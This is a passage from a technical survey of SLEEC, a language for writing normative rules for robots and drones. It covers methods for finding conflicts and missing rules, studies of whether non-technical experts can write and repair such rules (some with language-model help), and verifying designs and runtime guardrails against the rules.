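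When the program checks for insufficiency, a trace shows that the rules have this fault, and the program presents it to the stakeholders as an example of what could go wrong. When it checks for vacuous conflict, redundancy or over-restrictiveness, a trace shows that the rules do not have the fault, while a proof that no trace exists shows that they do. The program works back through this proof to find the parts of the rules that it depends on, and highlights them.

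Situational conflicts are harder to find, because the program has to find the start of a sequence of events and then show that every possible continuation breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues replace this with a simpler search. Every SLEEC time limit covers an unbroken interval, so the program looks for a moment when one rule still requires an event and another forbids it for all the remaining time. It also checks for fallbacks, since a robot that cannot give the required response may still be able to follow the `otherwise` part of the rule.

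Every conflict that this search finds is real, but the search can miss some. It may overlook a dead end that depends on a prohibition that is not yet in force but that other rules will later oblige the robot to trigger. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence that the rules have no situational conflicts than that they have none of the other faults.

Researchers outside the SLEEC groups have also linked conflicts to satisfiability. *On Conflicts and Satisfiability in Metric Timed Normative Logics* (Kharraz, Schneider and Leucker, 2024) characterises conflicts in another timed language for norms by whether a formula and its parts can be true.

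### Checking two rules at a time

The York group's method checks rules in pairs. Its tool runs the tock-CSP processes for both rules in parallel, with one `tock` per second. The processes synchronise on every event that appears in both rules and use the same values for the measures. The model checker FDR then searches for a state in which they get stuck. Yaman and colleagues define two rules as free of conflict if every run that they jointly allow has a continuation that includes at least one `tock` and at least one other event.

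They apply this to two rules for the firefighting drone:

```
RuleA  when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25
       then GoHome within 1 minute

Rule3  when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes
```

FDR finds a run in which the battery becomes critical at 20 °C and the drone sounds its alarm 13 seconds later. At second 60, counted from when the battery became critical, RuleA requires the drone to go home before any more time passes, but Rule3 forbids it to go home until second 313. This is a deadlock, because nothing can happen and time cannot pass.

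A drone that went home in the first 13 seconds would have avoided the conflict, because it would have satisfied RuleA before the alarm brought Rule3 into force. The FDR check shows that the rules can leave a drone unable to comply, but not that a sensible drone would end up in this situation.

Going home early does not help if the alarm comes first. Suppose the alarm sounds at second 0, which prohibits the drone from going home until second 300, and the battery becomes critical at second *s*. RuleA then requires the drone to go home by second *s* + 60. If *s* is less than 240, that deadline passes while the prohibition still applies.

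The drone could avoid even this by never sounding its alarm, but Rule2 requires an alarm within two seconds if the camera starts near a person. If an operator starts the camera near a bystander and the battery becomes critical a minute later, the drone cannot obey all three rules. Checking only RuleA and Rule3 does not reveal this conflict.

Under the Toronto definitions, the run that FDR found is a situational conflict. It ends in deadlock at second 60, but the drone can no longer avoid this once it sounds the alarm at second 13. Someone repairing the rules would probably learn more from what happened at the alarm than from the deadlock.

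The two methods can also give different answers about whether two rules conflict. Yaman and colleagues give two rules for a low battery. With a person nearby and a temperature of 33 °C, one requires the drone to go home and the other requires it to sound its alarm, neither with a deadline. A drone could do both, but each rule mentions both events, and in tock-CSP each process accepts only the response it is waiting for, so each blocks the other. Time can pass but nothing else can happen, so the York tool reports a "timed deadlock". Under the Toronto definitions, the rules do not conflict, because the drone can obey them by doing both at the same moment.

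Checking pairs also misses redundancies that involve more than two rules. In the earlier curtain example, the signalling rule and the 20-minute rule together made the 30-minute rule redundant, but neither did so alone. The York method does not include concerns or purposes either, so it cannot detect insufficiency or over-restrictiveness.

The York group chose to check rules in pairs to keep each check small. A set of 39 rules has 741 pairs, but the tool needs to check only those that share an event. The group's first study of the dressing robot used four rules, and only one pair shared an event.

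### A refused call and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues apply both methods to a small set of rules for the ALMI robot. Rule R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Rule R3 forbids the same call for 4 minutes after a fall if the user does not assent.

Suppose someone falls and refuses help at minute 0, and the smoke alarm sounds later, at minute *a*. The robot has to call between *a* and *a* + 2, but it may not call between 0 and 4. If the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, the robot cannot obey both rules, because *a* + 2 is at most 4 and calling is prohibited for the whole period in which it is required.

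Calinescu and colleagues say that the conflict arises if the alarm sounds within 3 minutes of the fall. They give the length of the prohibition as 3 minutes in their text and 4 in their table of rules, but neither length makes the clash unavoidable throughout those first 3 minutes. With a 4-minute prohibition, a robot that detects smoke at minute 3 can wait until just after minute 4 and still call in time. With a 3-minute prohibition, the clash is unavoidable only if the alarm sounds in the first minute. The 3-minute window makes sense if "conflict" includes any delay to the fire call under a 3-minute prohibition.

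They suggest cutting the prohibition to 1 minute. The table shows what the robot can do before and after this repair.

| Smoke alarm sounds | Call due | With a 4-minute prohibition | With a 1-minute prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds before the fall, no call yet | By 30 seconds after the fall | Cannot obey both rules | Cannot obey both rules |
| 1 minute after the fall | Between minutes 1 and 3 | Cannot obey both rules | Can call just after minute 1 |
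| 3 minutes after the fall | Between minutes 3 and 5 | Can call just after minute 4 | Can call at once |

The repair removes the clash for every alarm that follows the fall. The rules still clash if the user falls one to two minutes after the alarm and the robot has not yet called. A robot that always calls as soon as it detects smoke would avoid this.

The repair also weakens the user's refusal. Someone who has slipped and wants to get up unaided used to have four minutes before the robot was allowed to call, and now has one, even though there is almost never a fire. If there is a fire, the robot may still have to wait most of a minute before reporting it.

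This is only one of several possible repairs. Any prohibition shorter than two minutes would remove the clash for alarms after the fall, so 1 minute 50 seconds would work as well as 1 minute. Allowing more than four minutes for fire calls would also work, though few people would want that. Because all of these would pass a checker, the stakeholders have to decide how long a refusal should count and how much delay is tolerable in a fire. They should treat this as an ethical decision and make it knowingly, rather than accept the first number that removes the error.

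Keeping the four minutes and adding an exception for smoke to R3 would cover only smoke already present at the moment of the fall, because SLEEC evaluates an exception when the rule is triggered. An alarm that sounded a minute later would not change what R3 requires.

Yaman and colleagues suggest resolving a similar clash in the dressing robot by treating the two kinds of call as separate events. If ALMI had one event for reporting a fall and another for reporting a fire, a refusal could block the fall call for the full four minutes without delaying the fire call. The engineers would have to make the robot distinguish between the calls, but nobody would lose any protection.

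Calinescu and colleagues come close to this when they describe how to build the robot and let a smoke alarm override the prohibition. With that priority, the clash would not arise and the prohibition could have stayed at four minutes. But the priority is not in the rules, so a lawyer who read only the rules would not know about it.

### A person who cannot answer

The robot is supposed to get help for an unconscious person, who cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues say that under R3 no run allows it to do so, and they classify this as over-restrictiveness. Their claim is true only of the first four minutes, because R3 permits a call afterwards. To expose the fault, the stakeholders would have to write the purpose with a deadline, such as a call within four minutes for an unresponsive user.

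The checker would also need to be given the fact that an unresponsive user cannot assent. Otherwise, given that purpose, it could produce a run in which the user is unresponsive but assents, and report no problem. The method in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* uses its relations between capabilities to supply such facts to the consistency checks.

Calinescu and colleagues combine their two repairs in a new rule, R3'. It keeps the basic duty from R3 and changes the exception to:

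```
unless (not humanAssents and userResponsive)
then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 minute
```

The robot must now call within four minutes if a person does not respond. This requires a new capability to detect whether the person responds, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response. If the robot interprets a groan as a response, R3' forbids the call for a minute and never requires one afterwards.

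The stakeholders who worked on the larger ALMI rule set repaired their version of this conflict differently. According to the University of Toronto's file, they replaced the rule about falls with three others. The first requires the robot to ask about calling for help after a fall. The other two forbid it to call the emergency services or inform the caregiver if the user does not assent.

This repair removed the only rule that required an emergency call after a fall. A robot that asked, heard "yes" and then did nothing would obey all the new rules. One of the original concerns covered a related case, in which the robot fails to call for help when someone on the floor is occupied and at high risk, but the stakeholders had deleted it as spurious.

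They dealt with the late smoke call by adding a rule with a two-minute deadline, but kept the old five-minute rule, which the new one makes redundant. Another round of checks would detect that redundancy, but would find the missing duty to call after a fall only if somebody first wrote it down as a concern.

### Results for nine systems

Feng and colleagues tried their method on rules for nine systems, some deployed and others still being designed. For each system, a team of two to five people wrote the rules and reviewed them by hand. The team then met the method's developers, who ran the checks, and the team decided which reported faults were genuine.

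| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictive | Insufficiencies | False alarms | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, home-care robot | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30.0 |
| ASPEN, forest protection | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25.3 |
| AutoCar, giving priority to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 27.7 |
| BSN, health monitoring | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 46.0 |
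| DressAssist, dressing robot | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20.3 |
| CSI-Cobot, factory robot | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 25.3 |
| DAISY, hospital triage | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 30.4 |
| DPA, checking data agreements | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 21.4 |
| SafeSCAD, driver attention | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 42.4 |
| Total | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 | |

The checks found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the teams had removed them during the manual review. Such conflicts are the easiest to notice, since they arise every time the rule applies. The 20 situational conflicts remained after the review. Each involved only two or three rules and depended on the values of two or three measures, out of 20 to 33 in the system. To notice one, a reader would have had to think of the right rules and circumstances together.

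More than half of the genuine faults were insufficiencies, and every system had at least one. This seems plausible, because reviewers reading a document line by line look at what it contains and may not notice that a rule is missing.

All six false alarms were also insufficiencies. "False alarm" here means that the team decided its rules did not need to prevent the behaviour, not that the program had made a logical mistake. Some of these decisions took long discussion, such as whether patients should be able to disconnect their health sensors. Another team might have counted some of the six as genuine.

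The Toronto checks took less than a minute for each system on an ordinary laptop with 8 GB of memory. The York group's checks of 21 rules for a dressing robot took up to 38 minutes. This comparison is rough because the rules and faults were different, but the Toronto checks are fast enough for a team to run during a meeting.

The published totals do not agree. The table adds up to 68 genuine faults, but the paper's abstract gives 62, probably because the researchers subtracted the six false alarms from a total that already excluded them. A separate table of repairs covers 63 faults. It has four fewer than the first table for AutoCar and one fewer for DressAssist, which matches the number of situational conflicts in each system.

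*LEGOS-SLEEC*, the later paper about the tool, reports only 40 faults in what appear to be the same 233 rules, and gives no breakdown. The insufficiencies and over-restrictive cases add up to 40, so the later count may have left out conflicts and redundancies, but the match could be a coincidence.

About 60% of the repairs to the rule sets added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. The AutoCar team added 20 rules to its original 19. New rules can introduce new conflicts, or redundancies like the one in ALMI, but Feng and colleagues do not report checking the revised sets. Other researchers could check them, because the University of Toronto publishes the rule sets from before and after validation.

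The evaluation does not measure how many faults the method missed. Nobody planted known faults to see whether the program would find them, and the teams had no complete list of faults to compare with the results. The number of insufficiencies also depends on how many concerns each team wrote down. The table lists only one insufficiency for DressAssist, which may mean that its rules were thorough or that its team thought of fewer things that could go wrong.

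## Whether people without technical training can write and repair the rules

Every team that wrote part of the 233 rules included an engineer or a safety analyst, and the developers of the checking program ran it for them, so it is unclear how well a lawyer or an ethicist would manage alone. Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, write that SLEEC "has proven accessible" to people without a technical background, citing Yaman and colleagues. Yaman and colleagues had recruited five experts, four from law, ethics and psychology and one from engineering. The five wrote 13 rules for the firefighting drone and 14 for the dressing robot, and told the researchers that the language had an intuitive structure. Their opinion is encouraging, but they had just had help, and nobody tested what they had understood.

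"Accessible" could refer to four different skills. A person may be able to read a rule and say what the machine must do in a given situation, write a rule that means what they intend, find a fault in a set of rules, or repair one. Five studies bear on these skills:

| Study | Participants | Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaman and colleagues | Five experts, one an engineer | Write rules, then repair faults the tool had found | Faults and repairs; general feedback |
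| Feng and colleagues | Eight, half of them technical | Write rules in teams, then repair faults | Genuine faults, false alarms, kinds of repair |
| *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* | Five non-technical experts | Write rules and look for faults, with and without software | Faults left in the rules |
| *LEGOS-SLEEC* | Four, one a software engineer | Repair faults using two kinds of diagnosis | Time |
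| Kleijwegt and colleagues | Two small groups | Repair planted faults, with and without a language model | Time, attempts, faults repaired |

None of them tested reading by itself, for example by showing people an unfamiliar rule and asking whether a particular run obeys it.

### Misreadings in published rules

Some published rules suggest that such a test would be worthwhile. This one, for the dressing robot, comes from a set to which the five experts contributed 14 rules and the researchers seven:

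```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
unless not assentToSupportCalls
unless emergency
```

Yaman and colleagues explain that the robot needs the user's assent only if there is no emergency. Someone reading the rule as ordinary English would probably agree, taking the last line as an exception to the one before. In SLEEC, however, the last exception whose condition is true overrides everything above it, and the last line specifies no response. The rule therefore requires nothing in an emergency, even if the user is asking for help. To match their explanation, the last line would have to end with `then SupportCalled within 1 minutes`.

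The researchers checked the rule set for conflicts and redundancies, and then confirmed that a design for the robot satisfied this rule. Neither check was likely to expose the mistake, because a rule that requires too little is easy to satisfy and rarely conflicts with other rules.

Kleijwegt and colleagues use two rules for a care robot as their example of a conflict:

```
R1 when DetectUserFallen
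   then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
   unless emergencyLevel > L4 then CallEmergencySupport

R2 when DetectUserFallen and emergencyLevel < L2
   then not CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

R1 conflicts with R2 because it requires a call after a minor fall, which R2 forbids. R1 also has a problem that they do not mention. Its exception for the gravest emergencies was presumably meant to get help faster, but it has no deadline. In the York semantics, which their tool uses, a response without a deadline may come at any time, so the robot can delay indefinitely only for the person in most danger.

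The two examples show that specialists in SLEEC can publish a rule without noticing that it means something other than what they intended, so a lawyer's belief that they understand a rule is weak evidence that they do. Two examples are too few to show how often people misread the language.

### Writing rules

*LEGOS-SLEEC* describes what eight people found difficult when they wrote rules and checked them with the Toronto group's first tool. Five came from law, medicine, psychology, philosophy and ethics, and the others were two engineers and a safety analyst. Feng and colleagues, reporting on what appear to be the same rules, list a third engineer instead of the doctor.

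Their first complaint was that the tool gave no help with syntax errors. When they forgot to define an event, used the wrong type of data or misspelled a name, they had to guess what was wrong, which frustrated and delayed them. The Toronto group has since added error messages, auto-completion and rule templates. These mistakes should now be the easiest to avoid, because software can detect all of them.

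Event names cause a subtler problem. SLEEC does not allow two events in one response, so one of the drone rules uses a single event called `InformBystanderAndSprayWater`. A person reads this as two actions, but a checker treats it as one label with no connection to the separate event `SprayWater`. If another rule prohibited `SprayWater` in the same situation, the checker would report no conflict. Yaman and colleagues also found that the conflicts in the dressing robot's rules arose because different experts had written the same rule using different names.

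*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* tries to supply the missing relations between a system's events and measures. In its example, one rule mutes a robot's notifications when the battery is low and another sends the user a warning. A person can see that these clash, but a checker can detect the conflict only if someone has specified that the two events exclude each other. The researchers gave a language model, GPT-4, the names of a system's events and measures, with a definition and an example of each kind of relation, and asked which relations held. They had it write a justification before each answer, which seemed to reduce contradictory answers. A program then removed relations that were logically inconsistent with others, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist voted on the rest.

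This produced 103 relations for the nine systems with 233 rules, and the majority of voters accepted 53 of them. Reviewing the relations took 4 to 30 minutes per system. The accepted relations exposed 13 new faults, of which seven were redundancies and six were vacuous conflicts. The vacuous conflicts are the more impressive result, since earlier checks of the same rules had found none. Nine of the 13 faults were in one system, the hospital triage robot.

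Almost half of the relations GPT-4 suggested were wrong, including 19 of the 25 for the self-driving car. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model would probably do better. But errors matter less here than in most uses of a language model, because a lawyer can judge without training in logic whether a door can open and close at the same moment. The study does not show how many true relations GPT-4 missed.

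### Looking for faults by hand

The same paper has the best evidence on whether non-technical people can find faults without software. Two pairs of experts wrote rules for Tabiat, a phone app that monitors people with a chronic lung disease, and Casper, a robot that helps people with dementia at home.

| System | Writers | Method | Rules | Conflicts and redundancies left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabiat | Philosopher and psychologist | No set method, checked by hand | 19 | 0 |
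| Casper | Lawyer and doctor | York method, checked by hand | 57 | 36 |
| Tabiat | Lawyer and doctor | York method, checked by software | 28 | 0 |
| Casper | Philosopher and psychologist | York method, checked by software | 26 | 0 |

The lawyer and the doctor wrote rules easily. The York method required them to consider each capability in turn, and they wrote three times as many rules as the pair without a method. Checking the rules was harder. Of the 36 remaining faults, 22 were vacuous conflicts, and the researchers concluded that reviewing 57 rules by hand was infeasible.

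The zeros in the last two rows were guaranteed, because those pairs kept revising their rules until the checker found no problems. They needed up to three rounds and at least twice as long as the pair that used the York method without software. Both pairs did finish, though, which means they could act on the program's reports. They also said that the checks for missing and excessive rules made them more confident that they had written enough.

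### What a diagnosis should contain

When software finds a fault, people have to understand the report. The eight stakeholders complained that the first version of LEGOS-SLEEC gave them far too much detail. To explain a conflict, it printed the value of every measure at every moment of a run, and the systems had 25 measures on average. When the rules failed to prevent some harm, it printed the same kind of detail but did not point to the rules that might need changing.

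The new version prints only the measures that matter to the conflict. For a missing or weak rule, it omits the irrelevant measures and lists the existing rules that mention the same events. The Toronto group compared the two versions with four people, each of whom used the old diagnoses for two faults and the new ones for two others. The paper gives their times without a unit, presumably minutes:

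| Participant | Conflict, old | Conflict, new | Insufficiency, old | Insufficiency, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 6.27 | 2.49 | 6.46 | 2.45 |
| Doctor | 1.50 | 1.15 | 3.30 | 1.29 |
| Software engineer | 3.51 | 2.42 | 5.82 | 2.69 |
| Philosopher | 3.39 | 2.36 | 4.26 | 3.10 |

Everyone was faster with the new diagnoses. On average, the time fell by 43% for conflicts and 52% for insufficiencies. For conflicts, the old version showed 15 or 21 measures, of which people used one or three. The new version showed three, and all but one participant used all of them.

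The times reflect the participants as much as the tool. The psychologist and the doctor both used the old diagnosis for the same conflict in the ALMI care robot's rules, but the psychologist took four times as long. The doctor was also faster than the two people who used the new diagnosis for that conflict. With four participants, one slow start can change an average considerably.

The paper is inconsistent about who used which version first. According to the text, the software engineer and the philosopher started with the old one, but the labels in the table suggest that the psychologist and the doctor did. Either way, two people started with each version. The pair who started with the new version were slower when they moved to the old one, even though they had already practised, so practice alone does not explain the improvement. Auto-completion, which only the new version had, might explain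 part of it, and the researchers acknowledge that it saved time.

For insufficiencies, the researchers were less satisfied, although the times fell by more. Nobody had used any of the 18 or 31 measures in the old reports, so removing them saved reading but did not suggest a solution. The list of related rules helped when it was short. For the health monitor, it had three rules, of which one participant used one and the other used two. For the forest-protection drone, it had nine of the 15 rules in the whole set, and was little better than reading them all. The experiment also timed the repairs without assessing whether they were good.

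### A language model that explains conflicts

The York group's tools produce reports that are even harder to read. For R1 and R2 above, the model checker's counterexample consists of the fall, two readings of the emergency level and a series of `tock` events. It does not include either rule or the call that one rule requires and the other forbids.

Kleijwegt and colleagues built a tool, SLEEC-LLM, that gives a language model such counterexamples, along with the rules, their formal semantics and a plain English description of the system. The model has to name the two rules, describe a situation in which they clash, classify the problem and suggest two repairs, with a reason for each.

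In one test, researchers planted four faults in the rules for the ALMI robot and four in those for the forest drone. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair each set. Both groups used a language model for their first set and worked without it on their second. One group started with the robot's rules and the other with the drone's.

| Rules | Help from the model | Faults repaired | Time | Attempts |
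|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI robot | No | 2 of 4 | 25 minutes (limit) | 6 |
| Forest drone | No | 2 of 4 | 25 minutes (limit) | 8 |
| ALMI robot | Yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| Forest drone | Yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |

The researchers report that the model cut both the time and the number of attempts by 63%, which is the reduction per fault. Without the model, each group spent 25 minutes on two repairs, or 12.5 minutes per repair. With it, the groups averaged about 3.1 and 6.3 minutes per repair, or 4.7 overall, which is 63% less. Attempts per repair fell by 64%, from 3.5 to 1.25. Total time fell only from 50 minutes to 37.5, and total attempts from 14 to 10. These totals probably understate the benefit, since the groups without the model ran out of time with half their work undone.

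Both groups used the model first, so the comparison mixes the effect of the model with the effect of order. Practice should have helped them in the second task, without the model, which makes the model's advantage more convincing. But they may have been tired by then, or may have spent the first task accepting suggestions and learned little about repairing rules themselves. It would have helped to separate these effects if one group had started without the model.

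The participants said the explanations were useful and made them more confident. They also found syntax errors in some of the suggested rules, though such errors are easy to detect.

### Approving a repair without understanding it

In this study, people had finished when the checker reported no more problems. That standard is easy to meet with a bad repair. All of these changes would remove the conflict between R1 and R2:

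| Change | What the rules then require after a minor fall |
|---|---|
| Delete R2 | A call within 2 minutes |
| Limit R1 to level L2 and above | No call for 2 minutes, and no duty to call later |
| Delete R1 | The same, and no duty to call after a serious fall either |

The tool can suggest removing a rule as a repair. An ethicist who is tired and short of time might well agree to delete R1, particularly if the suggestion came with a fluent explanation about avoiding unnecessary calls. The checker would then report no problems.

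Asking the model to explain its suggestion does not solve this, because the tool is for people who cannot read the counterexample and so cannot tell whether the model has described it correctly. The highlights in LEGOS-SLEEC have an advantage because they come from the checker's own proof. But they do not suggest a repair, and Feng and colleagues' stakeholders had asked for suggestions.

People can miss a language model's mistakes even when they know the formal language it writes in. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes four attempts to have a language model turn written statements into code. The researchers accepted three wrong translations and discovered the errors only while preparing the paper. In one, about a satellite and the International Space Station, the code measured distance along the Earth's surface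 and ignored altitude, so it gave a distance of zero between a point in orbit and the ground directly below. The code ran and returned what looked like an answer. A lawyer reviewing such code would have had less chance of noticing the mistake, although four attempts are too few to estimate an error rate.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes two checks for rules that a model has translated from prose into Datalog, a logic-based programming language. The coverage check tests whether every relevant requirement in the prose has at least one formal rule, and the faithfulness check tests whether the prose justifies every formal rule. The coverage check would catch the deletion of R1, since no rule would be left to represent the requirement to get help after a fall. Both checks would suit lawyers, whose work includes comparing texts. But they would need an agreed English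 version to compare the rules with, and SLEEC's grammar has no place for one.

Other researchers are having language models do more of the writing. In *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2026), an expert describes a planning problem and supplies principles such as beneficence and privacy. A language model drafts ethical rules from these, and the user reviews and ranks the rules before a program makes a plan. If this becomes the usual way of working, people will mainly read and approve rules instead of writing them, and the SLEEC studies have not tested how well people read rules.

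### An experiment on all four skills

The existing studies can't settle this question, partly because of who took part. The stakeholders in Feng and colleagues' study were co-authors of the paper, as were those in the 2024 work on relations between capabilities. They had not developed the methods, but a co-author has more patience with a tool, and more training in it, than a nurse seeing it for the first time. *LEGOS-SLEEC* thanks its participants instead of listing them as authors, which is better, but there were only four.

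None of the five studies compares SLEEC with plain English or another notation. The York stakeholders preferred "unless" to if-then-else, but this preference does not measure how well they understood either form. Feng and colleagues leave a controlled study to future work.

A better experiment would recruit lawyers, ethicists and care workers with no connection to the language, and assign them at random to rules written in SLEEC, in if-then-else form or in careful English. To test how well participants read the rules, the organisers would show them short runs and ask whether each one obeys the rule. The runs should include known traps, such as the hot, deserted building under the drone's Rule4 or the emergency in the dressing robot's rule about falls. The organisers would first have to choose one of SLEEC's semantics, since the correct answer sometimes depends on that choice.

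In the writing task, participants would turn a described norm into a rule, and the researchers would test the rule on runs whose outcomes they had fixed beforehand. In the repair task, each participant would find and repair planted faults in several rule sets, with a language model's help on half of the sets and in varying order. Some of the model's suggestions should be deliberately bad, such as deleting the only rule that gets help for someone who has fallen. The researchers would measure the risk of blind approval directly by counting how many of these bad suggestions participants reject.

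Such a study would need only about 108 people, or 36 per notation. This assumes that scores on the reading test typically vary by 15 percentage points from person to person, and that a difference of 10 points between notations would matter in practice. By the standard formula, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference between any two notations.

If people understood SLEEC rules no better than plain English ones, the language could still be useful, because software can check SLEEC rules for conflicts but cannot guarantee the results of such a check on English. However, a lawyer's signature on a SLEEC rule would then be no more reliable than a signature on the English version, and teams would need another way to get approval, such as having the lawyer judge example runs.

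## Checking a design against the rules and enforcing them in operation

Engineers can check that a machine follows its rules before deployment, by comparing a model of its software with each rule, or during operation, by inspecting each action just before the machine takes it. The York group has worked mostly on checks before deployment, while most rule languages for agents built on language models rely on inspection during operation.

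### When a design conforms to a rule

The York tool already translates rules into tock-CSP processes, so it can check a design in the same notation. The usual test in CSP is refinement, which a design passes if the specification allows every run the design can produce. Almost any working machine would fail this test against a SLEEC rule. The drone's Rule2 mentions only the camera, the alarm and whether a person is nearby, and its process allows no other events. A drone that sprayed water on a fire would therefore fail this rule, which is about warning bystanders.

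Yaman and colleagues avoid this with their own definition of conformance. A design conforms to a rule if every run of the design matches some run that the rule allows. Two runs match if:

- they contain the same events in the same order, ignoring any that the rule does not mention
- every measure in the rule has the same value in both runs at each of those events.

The comparison must also keep the `tock` events that mark time, although the printed definition leaves them out. Without them, a drone that went home one second after its alarm would look the same as one that waited six minutes.

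The design may read its measures in a different order from the rule's process, and may read measures the rule does not use. Calinescu and colleagues explain that a rule about temperature does not require a machine to have its own thermometer if it can find out the temperature another way. The design must still read every measure the rule reads, but the definition treats the latest reading as the current value, however old it is. Taken literally, the definition would allow a drone to look for people the first time its camera started and never look again.

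Conformance also means little for a rule without a deadline. In the version that Yaman and colleagues verified, the dressing robot's rule on falls requires the robot to call support if the user assents, but sets no time limit. A robot that never called anyone would conform, because it could always make the call later.

### Drawing a design in RoboChart

Few robot engineers write process algebra, so the York group uses RoboChart, a diagram notation for robot control software. An engineer draws state machines, with boxes for what the robot is doing and arrows for changes between states. An arrow can have a trigger event and a guard, a condition that must be true. RoboChart also has clocks and deadlines. A program turns the diagram into tock-CSP, and the model checker FDR checks the result against each rule. Getir Yaman and colleagues include this check in their toolkit, alongside the editor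 and the search for conflicts.

The dressing robot's design includes two state machines that run at the same time:

| State machine | States | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `DressingService` | Idle, Dressing, Abandoned | Dresses the user on request. After giving up, it seeks agreement to try again for two minutes, then decides whether to call support |
| `MonitoringService` | Idle, OpenCurtains | Responds to falls and to requests to open the curtains |

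Both use an operation called `CallSupportDecision`, which checks whether the user assents to support calls and, if so, makes the call.

### The engineer's one-minute deadline

Yaman and colleagues checked this design against four rules written by experts. The design met the rules on how long dressing may take, on the curtains and on falls. It failed the rule on abandoned dressing, which sets a two-minute wait before a call to support.

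This is the early call to support mentioned above, and it came from the shared operation. To meet the separate one-minute requirement for falls, the engineer had put a 60-second deadline into `CallSupportDecision`. FDR returned this run:

1. The user falls.
2. The robot starts dressing the user.
3. It reads that the user assents to support calls and begins a call.
4. It reads a room temperature of −2 °C.
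5. It gives up on dressing.

The run contains no `tock`, so the clock has not yet advanced. The deadline requires the call to go through by second 60, but the rule on abandoned dressing forbids it until second 120. The temperature is unrelated to the fault. FDR had to fill in some value, and the odd one it used could easily mislead a person reading the run.

If the engineer had written the extra requirement as a SLEEC rule, the York tool's search for conflicts could have found the clash before anyone drew the design. The tool compared the existing rule on falls with the rule on abandoned dressing but found no conflict because the rule on falls had no deadline.

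Yaman and colleagues suggest removing the fault by changing the deadline or separating the two kinds of call. The experts could also change the rule itself.

| Change | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the one-minute deadline | The call waits until the two minutes are over | If the robot gives up on dressing 50 seconds after a fall, the call comes no sooner than 170 seconds after it |
| Use separate events for the two calls | A fall call can go through while a dressing call waits | The robot must distinguish the calls, and someone must rewrite the rules |
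| Apply the dressing rule only if the user has not fallen | The two-minute wait does not begin after a fall | It still delays the call if the user falls during the wait |

The run also shows the robot beginning to dress someone who has just fallen, because nothing connects the two state machines. No rule covers this. The design also has the robot open the curtains after a fall without checking whether the user is dressed. This conforms to the curtain rule, which applies only when the user asks for the curtains to be opened. Checking a design against the rules cannot reveal that a rule is missing, though a person who reads the design or the counterexample may notice.

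Some faults are much easier to resolve because nobody needs to debate which value matters more. Calinescu and colleagues describe a possible design for the ALMI care robot in which the engineers prioritised finishing the current task. When the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, the robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to establish that the user assents and call for help. Rule R3 allows only four minutes, so the engineers must make the robot drop the errand sooner.

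### What a proof about a model leaves out

A proof can depend on the range chosen for each numeric measure. Yaman and colleagues give 0 to 35 as an example. The drone design starts recording only when the temperature is above 35 °C, so with that range it would never record and would pass every rule about recording. They must have used a wider range for the drone, since their counterexample contains a reading of 36. A team that chose too narrow a range could prove that a design follows a rule without checking the behaviour the rule covers.

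The model must also be small enough to search. Three state machines with 50 states each have up to 125,000 combinations, and adding a clock that counts to 120 seconds can raise the total to about 15 million. Yaman and colleagues expect individual rules to stay simple, but warn that the model of the machine may become complex and that FDR does not handle timed models especially well. They suggest theorem proving, simulation and testing as alternatives.

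The most serious limit is that a proof covers only what the model contains. The drone's model reads `personNearby` as true or false, so the proof covers what the control software does with that value but not the vision software that produced it. The deadline for calling support also rests partly on an assumption about the telephone connection, which the robot does not control.

Existing tools can generate code from a verified RoboChart model, so the control software on the robot should match the design that FDR checked. The RoboChart model does not cover the neural networks used for vision and speech. In an agent built on a language model, a neural network also chooses the actions, so a state machine can describe little of the agent's behaviour.

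### Rules as guardrails

Yaman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify a system in advance if it learns or adapts during operation. Calinescu and colleagues therefore reuse the same rules as guardrails, separate programs that monitor the robot's perceptions and decisions and constrain its actions. Engineers can update a guardrail when a user's consent or an emergency procedure changes, without fully retraining the robot.

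Calinescu and colleagues also put the rules into the training data, with examples of falls where the user does and does not assent. If a rule changes, the guardrail can be updated the same day, but the robot's learned behaviour will not change with it. The robot may keep attempting calls that the new rule forbids, which the guardrail can block. It may also fail to attempt calls that the new rule requires.

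Blocking works for prohibitions because the robot has to attempt the forbidden action first. But a robot can break a duty, such as R3's duty to call within four minutes, by doing nothing, which leaves no action to block. To enforce that duty, the guardrail would need its own clock and the ability to make the call itself.

A guardrail can also differ from the rule it is meant to enforce. Calinescu and colleagues repaired R3 so that it no longer forbids a call for someone who is unresponsive. But they describe its guardrail as preventing the call unless the user assents or a more urgent rule applies, such as the one for smoke. An engineer who followed that description literally would again block calls for an unconscious person. Someone therefore needs to check the guardrail against the rule, as they would a design.

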